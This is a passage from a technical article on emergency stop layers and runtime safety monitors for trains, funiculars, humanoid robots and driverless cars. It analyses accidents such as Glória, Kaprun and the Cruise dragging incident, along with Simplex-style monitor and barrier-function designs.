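In a machine with electric motors, the layer can open a switch in the motor's supply. It can also use a function called safe torque off, which blocks the signals that the power electronics need to turn the motor, usually within a few milliseconds. Both methods remove any regenerative braking, as the open breaker did at Halifax, so the friction brake has to be strong enough to stop the machine by itself and work without the motor supply.

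Cutting the power first also saves money, because the brake can be smaller. The example train then needs 198 kN of braking force instead of 318 kN. However, the stop now depends on the switch as much as on the brake, and switches can fail, for example when a heavy current welds the contacts together. On a small robot, a brake that can overpower the motors costs little, so it makes sense to fit one and also cut the power. On a train, such a brake may be too large, or its force may exceed the grip of the wheels. In that case, a second switch in series with the first is more practical.

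### The Glória funicular: enough force only with the cable

In Lisbon the power cut seems to have worked, but the brakes were too weak. The Glória funicular had two cars on a hill 276 metres long with an average gradient of 18 per cent. A cable running round a large wheel at the top connected the cars, so that each balanced the other's weight. On 3 September 2025 the cable came loose from the upper car shortly after it set off. The car ran down the hill, derailed on a bend and hit a building, killing 16 people.

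GPIAAF's *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), which Portugal's air and rail accident investigators published three days later, describes two brakes on each car. The main brake used compressed air to press eight shoes against steel rails in the cable slot. The other was a hand brake with a block on each wheel. If the cable lost tension, a mechanism on the car was supposed to apply the air brake at full force. A separate device at the top of the hill was supposed to detect the same loss and cut the electricity, which would also apply the air brake.

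The device at the top worked as designed, and the investigators found that the driver had quickly applied both brakes. The car still gained speed because, according to the investigators, the brakes as configured could not stop a moving car unless the cable balanced its weight. They concluded that the brakes were not a redundant system for a failure of the cable connection.

By a rough calculation, losing the cable raised the force needed to hold the upper car to more than five times the worst case in normal service. An empty car weighed about 14 tonnes, and Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers* reports 27 people aboard the upper one, so it weighed about 16 tonnes. On an 18 per cent grade, gravity pulls a car of that weight downhill with about 28 kN. With the cable attached, the pull comes only from the difference in weight between the two cars, which is about 5 kN when one is full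 and the other has no passengers.

The brakes probably had some effect. The early note put the speed at the first impact at about 60 km/h, but by October the investigators had used video and other recordings to lower the estimate to between 41 and 49 km/h. A car rolling freely over the same distance would have reached about 86 km/h. The difference implies that the brakes and other resistance absorbed roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the energy of the descent, with an average force of about 20 kN, when 28 kN was needed just to hold a steady speed. This estimate uses the average gradient and includes any energy the car lost as it derailed, so the brakes may have supplied less.

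Sources disagree about how a power cut affects the air brake. Gil Pires and Fisayo-Bambi (2025), in *Fatal Lisbon funicular crash linked to faulty cable and maintenance failures*, write that the power cut stopped the air brake from working and that the hand brake was too weak on its own. The German broadcaster DW published nearly the same sentence, so the two reports probably share a source and do not confirm each other. But according to GPIAAF, the air brake is designed so that a power cut applies it.

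According to BBC News' *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*, the preliminary report of October 2025 found that the emergency brake did not function properly and that nobody had ever tested it. This could mean that the air brake failed to apply, or that it applied but was too weak. The calculation above does not show which happened either, because the hand brake alone could have supplied 20 kN if the rails were dry. The final report should resolve this, but it is not expected until the end of March 2027, according to Lusa's *Prosecutor's Lisbon funicular crash report awaits test, expert reports* (2026).

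Before their final report, the investigators recommended checking whether the brakes on Lisbon's funiculars could stop a car after a cable failure. The formula makes this easy to check on paper, by removing the cable's pull, entering the weight of a full car and comparing the result with the measured force of the brakes. For other machines, the calculation should likewise leave out anything that helps in normal operation but that the stop layer has to act without, such as a counterweight, a trailer's own brakes or the learned controller's usual slowing before a ramp.

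### When stopping is not safe

A brake with enough force can still bring a machine to an unsafe state. In November 2000 a fire broke out on a funicular train as it climbed through a tunnel at Kaprun in Austria. The fire damaged the hydraulic system, and the loss of pressure applied the brakes, as fail-safe brakes are designed to do. The train stopped inside the tunnel, and 155 people died in the disaster. On many European trains a driver can now override a passenger's pull on the emergency handle, so that a burning train can leave a tunnel before it stops.

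Humanoid robots have this problem whenever someone presses the emergency stop. A robot on four wheels stays upright without power, but a humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls over when its motors switch off. When a stiff 1.7-metre pole topples, its top hits the ground at about 25 km/h. A 70-kilogram robot with limp joints would crumple and probably land more slowly, but it could still injure someone standing next to it.

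The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, while category 2 leaves the power on after the stop. The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1. A category 0 stop makes a humanoid fall. A category 1 stop gives it time to kneel or sit down, which takes perhaps a second or two, but its balance controller has to work throughout.

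This is a serious problem if the balance controller is learned, as many now are, because the emergency stop then depends on the software it is supposed to stop. A designer could give the robot a hand-written kneeling routine on a separate processor, with its own tilt sensor and a protected power supply. That routine might work if the robot is standing still on a flat floor, but it would have more trouble if the robot is already stumbling or halfway up a staircase. Dampers in the joints could slow a collapse without any software. The simplest protection is to keep people out of reach of a fall, as Agility Robotics did when it first put its Digit robots to work in warehouses.

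Safety standards do not yet fully cover these machines. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, was developed around arms bolted to the floor, which can usually lose power safely because brakes hold their joints. ISO 25785-1, a dedicated standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability" (those that must keep balancing to stay upright), was still in draft in 2025. Without a settled standard, a manufacturer has to define the robot's safe state itself and justify it to customers and regulators.

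How safe it is for a driverless car to stop depends on where it is and how many others have stopped. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

After the outage, Waymo said that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that replies were slow, and the cars waited where they were.

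Suppose 20 remote workers each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the latest to join will wait 15 minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this delay.

On an ordinary day, waiting in place would have been an acceptable state for each car, because one stationary taxi is a minor obstruction. During the outage, many cars stopped for the same reason, in a city whose junctions were already congested and whose fire engines needed to get through. A stop layer for a fleet therefore needs a fleet-wide specification, including how many machines may stop at once and how someone can move them. By Waymo's account, the driving software worked as designed, so a stronger or more independent brake would have made no difference.

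### Stopping or carrying on

When stopping is dangerous, the machine can instead enter a degraded mode, in which it keeps operating with reduced speed or abilities until it reaches a better place to stop. The table compares three responses for a driverless car whose main controller fails at 100 km/h on a motorway. The times are approximate.

| Response | Time | What the backup needs |
|---|---|---|
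| Brake in the lane | About 10 seconds | Brakes, stored energy and steering that holds the lane |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder | 20 to 30 seconds | Also a view of the lane edges and of nearby traffic |
| Drive on at 60 km/h to an exit 5 km away | 5 minutes | Nearly everything the main controller does, at a lower speed |

Engineers can build the first response from simple parts and test it thoroughly, but it leaves a stationary car in fast traffic. The third ends in a much safer place, but its backup has to see, plan and steer for minutes. Software that can do that on a busy road may well be learned too, and it could then share the weaknesses of the controller it replaces. On a fixed route, such as a shuttle's lane with no other traffic, a hand-written controller might be able to drive the whole distance.

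Even a short manoeuvre to a safer place can do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but here staying put would have been better. The taxi's software did not detect that the woman was underneath.

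A degraded mode also needs a plain stop in case it fails too. For the motorway car, this means brakes that can still stop it in the lane if the backup can no longer detect the road on the way to the shoulder. For a humanoid, it means that someone can still cut the power if the kneeling routine goes wrong, and that nobody is standing where the robot would fall.

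## Giving the stop layer its own sensors and trigger

A separate brake, even one strong enough to stop the machine, adds little if its trigger is the same driver, sensor or estimate that has already gone wrong. At Wädenswil, the driver believed the motors were already braking, so had no obvious reason to use another brake. Since the early days of electric traction, railways have added triggers that depend less on the driver, though some of them would not have helped at Wädenswil.

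### From the driver to the braking curve

The least independent trigger is the person at the main controls. A driver can react to things no designer thought of, such as smoke or a shout from the platform, but can't correct their own mistake until they notice it. A conductor with an emergency valve is more independent, but has to judge from the feel of the train that something is wrong and then overrule the driver.

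A dead man's device applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal or, like the alerter on CSX 8888, if the driver stops responding to a prompt. It checks whether the driver is awake but not whether the driver's actions are correct, so it would not have acted at Wädenswil, where the driver was working the controls.

The Railway Hub's *Swiss Re 4/4 Locomotives* lists a dead-man's handle and an automatic train stop as equipment on a Swiss express type introduced in 1946, two years before the accident. It is unclear whether the Wädenswil train had either. An automatic train stop brakes a train that passes a signal set against it, so it would not have reacted to a train gaining speed between signals.

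An overspeed trip measures an axle's speed and, if it exceeds a fixed limit, cuts the power and applies the brakes. It would have acted at Wädenswil because it doesn't depend on which mode the driver thinks the motors are in. Suppose the train should descend at 40 km/h and the trip is set at 50 km/h. If the slope and the motors together accelerate the train at 0.8 m/s², it goes from 40 to 50 km/h in three and a half seconds. The trip then cuts the power, and the air brakes from the earlier example stop the train in about 190 metres.

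A fixed trip speed can't account for what lies ahead, though. In 1988 a Danish express crossed a set of points at Sorø at 100 km/h or more, where the limit was 40, and eight people died. A trip set for the train's top speed would not have triggered.

Automatic train protection solves this by sending the train the speed limits ahead and the distance to each. A computer on the train then calculates the highest speed from which it can still slow down in time:

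*v* = √(*v*ₜ² + 2*ad*)

Here *v*ₜ is the speed limit ahead, *d* the distance to it and *a* the deceleration the brakes can guarantee on that gradient. Plotting the permitted speed against distance gives a braking curve, and the computer brakes the train if its measured speed goes above the curve. Real systems also allow for the delay before the brakes take hold. If *a* is 0.5 m/s², a train may travel at 80 km/h 500 metres from a buffer stop, but at only 36 km/h 100 metres away.

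| Trigger | What it checks | Response to a Wädenswil-type error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The driver's own judgement | None until the driver notices the mistake |
| Dead man's device | Whether the driver is responding | None |
| Fixed overspeed trip | Axle speed against one number | Brakes when the train passes that number |
| Automatic train protection | Axle speed against the limits and distances ahead | Brakes at the limit for the slope, or earlier if a stop is close |

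On the slope, train protection would not have acted much sooner than a well-chosen trip, but it would have been more useful at the bottom, where the train had to stop.

The braking curve is only as reliable as its value for *a*. Switzerland's accident investigators, SUST, describe a train that ran away near Sainte-Croix on a line with gradients of up to 4.4 per cent. After two emergency stops and several handling errors, its automatic brake had too little force left to hold it, and a better trigger would not have restored that force.

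The trigger's command must also reach the brake without passing through the controller it is meant to overrule. In another Swiss case, a train failed to stop at Sendy-Sollard station and ran on for about 900 metres. SUST found that the locomotive's two axles had locked and that its electronic controls had released its air brake and kept it from reapplying. Only the two loaded wagons were still slowing the train. An automatic trigger that used the same controls would probably have failed too.

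Equipment on the track avoids this dependence. After the brakes of a Swiss cargo train failed, the driver jumped off and the train ran for 15 kilometres with nobody aboard. Emergency braking systems along the line in Italy slowed the train and stopped it in a freight yard, according to IamExpat's *Driver leaps from runaway Swiss cargo train after brakes fail*. A dead man's device could not have stopped the train because it works by applying the train's own brakes, which had already failed.

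### When the monitor sees what the controller sees

An overspeed trip works just as well on a machine with a learned controller, since it needs only a wheel sensor and a speed threshold. But a driverless car can be within the speed limit and still about to hit someone. To prevent the collision, its stop layer has to detect what is in front of the car, and the easiest way is to reuse the output of the neural network that already does this for the controller.

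A network shared by the controller and the monitor is a common cause of failure. If it misses a white trailer across the road, the controller keeps driving and the monitor doesn't brake. Running a second copy of the network on another computer protects against a computer failure, but both copies make the same mistake when given the same image.

A perception error also contributed to the Cruise accident of October 2023, in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian after a Nissan threw her into its path. The two cars had set off side by side when their light turned green. The pedestrian crossed the taxi's lane against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

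According to Exponent, the taxi had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. The taxi's software then recognised her only intermittently, last doing so 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi braked because it detected something in the road ahead, without identifying what it was. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after it first made contact with her.

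The taxi's collision detection system registered the impact, but it relied on the perception software's record of nearby objects to work out which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was mostly hidden from the lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, and they detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact.

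The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it began to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

The manoeuvre ended because the wheel-speed sensors showed one rear wheel turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the first contact. The taxi came to rest three seconds later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The pedestrian's legs had been visible to a side camera throughout. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident, so a spare computer running the same software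 would not have helped.

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided the initial collision. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman points to Exponent's calculation that the taxi would have missed her if it had begun braking as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. That calculation allows no time for the software to recognise what had happened, so a fast system might still have hit her, though at a lower speed.

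The dragging was much easier to prevent. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for remote staff to confirm that it could move. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. A stop layer with a contact sensor could enforce the wait by holding the brakes after any impact until a person releases them. The layer would not need to identify what the car had hit, or where.

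The drawback is that a car with a scratched bumper would block a lane until someone answered. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars move by themselves. But impacts are rare, and a short wait after each one seems acceptable.

### A detector simple enough to check

To prevent an impact, rather than just hold the brakes after one, the stop layer needs its own obstacle detector, and engineers have to be able to work out what the detector will miss. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built such a detector for cars in *Perception Simplex*, which adapts the Simplex architecture. In that architecture, a monitor hands control from a capable but unproven controller to a simple proven one.

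Apollo 5.0, software from the Chinese company Baidu, drives the car using neural networks. A hand-written algorithm, Depth Clustering, runs alongside it and looks for obstacles in the lidar data. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed, and the car could hit it within the time needed to stop, the safety layer brakes.

The detector can be simple because, to avoid a collision, it only has to sense that something is in the way and measure how close it is, without identifying it. It can safely underestimate the distance to an obstacle, but not overestimate it by much.

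A lidar sends out a stack of beams at different angles. The algorithm takes each vertical column of measured points from the bottom up, assumes that the lowest point is on the road, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is about zero on a flat road and about 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. When two beams hit an upright surface, the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more and the algorithm can't miss the surface.

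The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for the algorithm to be certain of finding it. For an obstacle of a given height, this sets a guaranteed detection distance. Subtracting a small safety margin leaves a distance *D* in which the car must be able to stop, and therefore a safe speed:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Here *a* is the car's deceleration and *L* is the delay before it brakes. This is the braking curve again, with the detector's guaranteed range in place of the distance to a signal. For the simulated car, the safe speed was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. At that speed the car needed only 21 metres to stop, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres.

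The figure also assumes a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The safety layer's computation alone took up to about 0.05 seconds, and real brakes need time to build up force. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road, the safe speed falls to about 43 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic check counted 7,402 as detected and flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

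Zero misses in 7,565 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same vehicle counts again in each successive lidar frame and the 16 scenes of 20 seconds each total just over five minutes of driving. The geometric proof is better evidence, as long as its assumptions hold.

They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle, at eight starting speeds and ten distances. In a third of the runs, they deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output. Below the safe speed, the safety layer did as well in these runs as a car that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate full braking.

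The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The researchers list four fatal crashes as motivation for the design, and in three of them the obstacle was a truck or pedestrian crossing the road. In the fourth, a car hit a stationary crash barrier at about 71 mph, far above the simulated car's limit of 40 mph. The layer might well have braked in some of these crashes, but it could not have guaranteed a stop in any.

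The guarantee also does not cover obstacles too close to the car. The algorithm needs one point on the road in front of each obstacle, but the lowest beam of the roof lidar on the Waymo cars reached the road 6.7 metres away. The algorithm could not have been relied on to find the pedestrian under the Cruise taxi. Sensors mounted lower on the car would narrow this gap.

Fog can also make the detector fail. By the researchers' rule of thumb, dense fog cuts a lidar's range to a hundredth of normal, so the simulated car's lidar would reach only one metre. Its lowest beam met the road at 3.9 metres, so the algorithm would have no usable data. If the learned controller relies on the same lidar, fog impairs the controller and the detector at once, and the stop layer needs another way to detect fog and slow the car.

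### Letting the two channels exchange information

A detector that treats every nearby object as a danger will often trigger a stop for a car parked in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these false stops by letting the safety layer and the learned controller exchange information.

The safety layer can alert the controller to an obstacle it has missed and let it plan a new route. The layer then checks the new plan and brakes if the plan is unsafe. This adds little risk, provided the layer keeps its own deadline and starts braking while there is still room to stop.

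The safety layer uses the controller's learned lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified output like this.

The researchers tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a learned driving system called TransFuser++. The weather was clear and there was no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle added. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

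| Design | Collisions, own lane | Routes completed, own lane | Collisions, next lane | Routes completed, next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A run ended once the car had braked to a stop, so the car could not complete a route with either safety layer when the obstacle was in its lane. TransFuser++ can't accept instructions to replan, so the researchers tested the replanning link in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough. The researchers have not yet tested the two links together.

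The rise from one completed route to seven is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single kind of scene. The benefit still matters, because a car that stops abruptly beside every parked van risks being hit from behind, and its owner will be tempted to switch the safety layer off.

The price is that a lane error can now mislead the safety layer. If the network misses a stopped truck and also places the lane boundary wrongly, the layer may find the truck, assign it to the next lane and merely release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues give formulas for the chance of an unsafe action when lane and obstacle detection both fail:

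- Learned system alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂
- Perception Simplex: *f*₁
- Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

Here *f*₁ is the chance that the lane error causes an unsafe action by itself, *f*₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The paper describes the added risk as marginal, but its size depends on these three probabilities. If *f*₁ is 0.1, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, the chance of an unsafe action is 91 per cent for the learned system alone, 10 per cent for Perception Simplex and about 50 per cent for Synergistic Simplex.

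They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. Their guarantee therefore assumes correct lane detection, just as it assumes working brakes. But a brief lane error on a straight road may do no harm by itself. Perception Simplex would still brake for the truck during such an error, whereas Synergistic Simplex might not.

The proof also counts lane detection as independent because neither detector uses the other's output. In TransFuser++, however, one network produces both outputs from the same cameras and lidar. Low sun or an unfamiliar road surface could cause errors in both at once, so the case the guarantee doesn't cover may be more common than it would be if the faults were unrelated.

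The lane link makes the stop layer too dependent on the neural network, since the layer has to work when the learned controller is badly wrong. The layer could instead use the car's steering angle and width to calculate the strip of road the car is about to cover, and brake for anything in that strip regardless of the lane detector's output. It would still stop unnecessarily on some bends, where the strip briefly crosses a parked car, but no error in the neural network could make it ignore a truck straight ahead.

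## Deciding when to take over from a learned controller

A stop layer with its own sensors can detect danger without the learned controller's help, but it has to act early enough for the brakes to prevent a crash. If it acts too early, it keeps interrupting a controller that was driving safely, and the machine gets less work done.

### The Simplex architecture

Perception Simplex, the obstacle detector described above, is based on the structure of the Simplex architecture, an older design for control software. Engineers first used that architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

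The architecture pairs the learned controller with a safe controller, which is simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves. The safe controller might simply brake the machine to a standstill, or it might steer a robot back to its path. Many times a second, a monitor measures the machine's state, such as position and speed, and applies a switching rule that determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes. Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the learned controller. A tram with two brakes had nearly the same parts, but the driver served as the monitor and the switching rule was unwritten.

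*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the controller itself, so they can retrain it without repeating the safety proof, as long as the switching rule already allows for the worst command the controller could give. The proof does assume that the monitor measures the state correctly, which is one reason to give the monitor separate perception.

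Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later extended to other aircraft. In the standard's terms, the general method is run-time assurance, the unproven part is the complex function, and the backup is the recovery function.

### The recoverable region

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still prevent harm. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. If the safe controller only brakes, the region contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can stop before reaching the obstacle.

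Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 3 m/s², and they take 0.2 seconds to act. If it holds its speed during the delay, it covers 2 metres before the brakes act and 16.7 metres while braking, or 18.7 metres in all. But the learned controller may still be accelerating the car during the delay. If *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay, *c* the acceleration and *b* the braking, the stopping distance is:

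*d* = *vτ* + ½*cτ*² + (*v* + *cτ*)² / 2*b*

With an acceleration of 2 m/s², this comes to 20.1 metres. The car travels only 4 centimetres further during the delay, but it then has to brake from 10.4 m/s. A monitor that assumed a steady speed would switch at 18.7 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 km/h.

The rule must assume the hardest acceleration the motors can produce, even if the learned controller never accelerated towards an obstacle in testing, because the stop layer exists for the occasions when the controller does something unusual. If the layer also cuts the motor power within a few milliseconds, *c* drops to almost zero and the car needs little more than 18.7 metres.

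The monitor must also switch before the car reaches the edge of the region, because it checks the state only at intervals. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the car could be just over 20.1 metres away at one check and a metre too close at the next. The switching rule therefore has to account for every position the car could reach by the next check.

| What the rule allows for | Switching distance at 10 m/s |
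|---|---|
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 16.7 m |
| Also a delay of 0.2 s at steady speed | 18.7 m |
| Also acceleration of 2 m/s² during the delay | 20.1 m |
| Also 0.1 s between checks | 21.8 m |
| All of these, but braking at only 2 m/s² on a wet road | 31.2 m |

A wet road adds more distance than all the other allowances together. If the designer sets the takeover rule for wet roads, it will interrupt the controller unnecessarily on dry ones, but if the rule is set for dry roads, it will sometimes take over too late when the road is wet. Measuring grip would help, but the measurement can be wrong and would become part of the safety case.

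### Machines that steer or balance

A machine that has to steer or balance seldom has such a simple formula. Engineers usually estimate the region with a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a marble in a bowl. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the safe controller works. If *x* lists the machine's deviations from the desired state, a common choice is:

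*V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*

Here *P* is a matrix of constants that engineers choose so that *V* always decreases inside the ellipsoid *V* < 1. A machine that starts inside the ellipsoid under the safe controller therefore stays inside and returns to the desired state.

Nesti and colleagues applied this method to a pendulum that balances upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network balanced it, with a conventional controller as the backup. The monitor switched to the backup when *V* reached 1 and returned control to the network only when *V* fell below 0.1. This gap, called hysteresis, prevents the two controllers from swapping back and forth. When a push would have made the pendulum fall under the network's control, the backup recovered it and the network then resumed.

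This monitor switched only after the pendulum had left the ellipsoid. The researchers acknowledge that a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks, and that the monitor should have predicted the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid lay well inside the true recoverable region. To check this margin, they simulated recoveries from a grid of points on the ellipsoid's boundary, with the model's constants varied by 5 per cent, and none failed. The margin is probably real, but a worn motor could reduce it without anyone noticing.

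A Lyapunov function of this kind guarantees eventual recovery, which may not be soon enough. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design backup controllers that must also meet a deadline, by requiring *V* to fall by a fixed fraction at every step. For example, to shrink a deviation to 2 per cent in 20 steps, *V* has to fall by about a third at each step. Faster recovery takes more force, so with limited motors, a tight deadline shrinks the region from which the system can recover.

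### How far ahead to look

Tests on a delivery robot show how badly a calculated region can fit a real machine. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) required their robot to stay within one metre of its path, as if on a pavement. The backup was a pair of hand-written path-following controllers, one aiming for 1 m/s and the other for 1.5 m/s. The slower one could recover from more states.

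The researchers calculated each controller's recoverable region in advance. They divided the possible states into small boxes, followed each box through a mathematical model of the robot, and kept those that returned to the path without crossing the limit. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the robot was driving, the monitor predicted where the main controller's command would take it and checked whether that state was in the region. The monitor used a region that only had to work for the upcoming bends, which was larger than one that had to work for every bend.

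In theory, the monitor needed to look only one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds. The researchers tested this in 4,000 simulated runs in which a fault reversed the steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then injected faults into the real robot as it drove around circular tracks. The table adds up their results for three tracks and three choices of backup.

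| Prediction time | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The simulation used the same equations as the proof, which left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. A longer prediction compensates by making the monitor switch earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the 0.75-second prediction by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. Zero violations in 70 interventions is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4 per cent.

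All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when the monitor could choose between the two backup controllers. With either one alone, there were none in 86 interventions. In simulation, the choice let the robot drift an average of 0.44 metres before the monitor stepped in, compared with 0.41 for the slower controller alone. That is a small benefit for a more complicated backup, and a designer would do better to start with one controller.

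The researchers also tried the monitor with a neural network trained to drive by imitating a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres. The monitor intervened about once per run, for about a second at most. This suggests the monitor will not hinder a competent controller, but the network was driving well, so these runs were not a hard test of a backup. The monitor's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control step.

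### Separate partitions on one computer

A monitor is of little use if the learned controller's software can crash it. Nesti and colleagues kept the two apart with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into partitions with their own processor cores, memory and devices. The neural network ran under Linux in one partition, while the monitor and safe controller ran in the other, which was the only one that could command the motors.

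The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. On the pendulum, a complete exchange with the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period, so a slight slowdown could have made a command late. The safe controller takes over if a command is late or Linux crashes.

The researchers used the same arrangement on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The safe partition measured distances with a lidar and defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar scan, or 100 milliseconds.

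To imitate a cyberattack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The safe partition limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. The attack was mild because it left the steering commands alone and stayed below the rover's top speed. In a separate test, the rover stopped in time when driven straight at a wall at nearly full speed. But the researchers had made the side zones smaller, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. An attack that steered the rover into a wall at full speed would have been a better test.

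Partitions protect against software crashes, late commands and many attacks, but both partitions depend on the same chip, power supply and hypervisor. A second computer would remove those common causes of failure, but it would add weight and use more electricity. A precaution that needs less of both is a brake that stays off only while the safe partition keeps sending a signal, much as air pressure holds off the brakes on a train. If the whole chip fails, the signal stops and the brake comes on.

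### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

A Simplex monitor leaves the learned controller alone until the last moment and then replaces it completely. A safety filter instead adjusts each command just enough to keep the machine safe. Most filters use a control barrier function, a number *B* that engineers calculate from the machine's state *x*. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give its three conditions:

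- *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- *B*(*x*) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- ∇*B*(*x*)·(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*B*(*x*)) ≥ 0 wherever *B*(*x*) ≥ 0.

The model behind the third condition is *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, which says how the state changes under a command *u*. The first term of the condition is therefore the rate at which *B* changes. The function *α* is zero when *B* is zero and grows with it. Far from danger, *B* may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross into an unsafe state. At each control step, the filter takes the learned controller's command *u*ₗ and finds the closest command that meets the third condition:

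minimise |*u* − *u*ₗ|² subject to ∇*B*·(*f* + *gu*) + *α*(*B*) ≥ 0

For the car, *B* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, *D* − *v*²/2*b*. If *α*(*B*) = *κB*, the third condition limits the acceleration to *b*(*κB*/*v* − 1). The table shows the result at 10 m/s, ignoring delays, when *κ* is 1 per second and the learned controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s².

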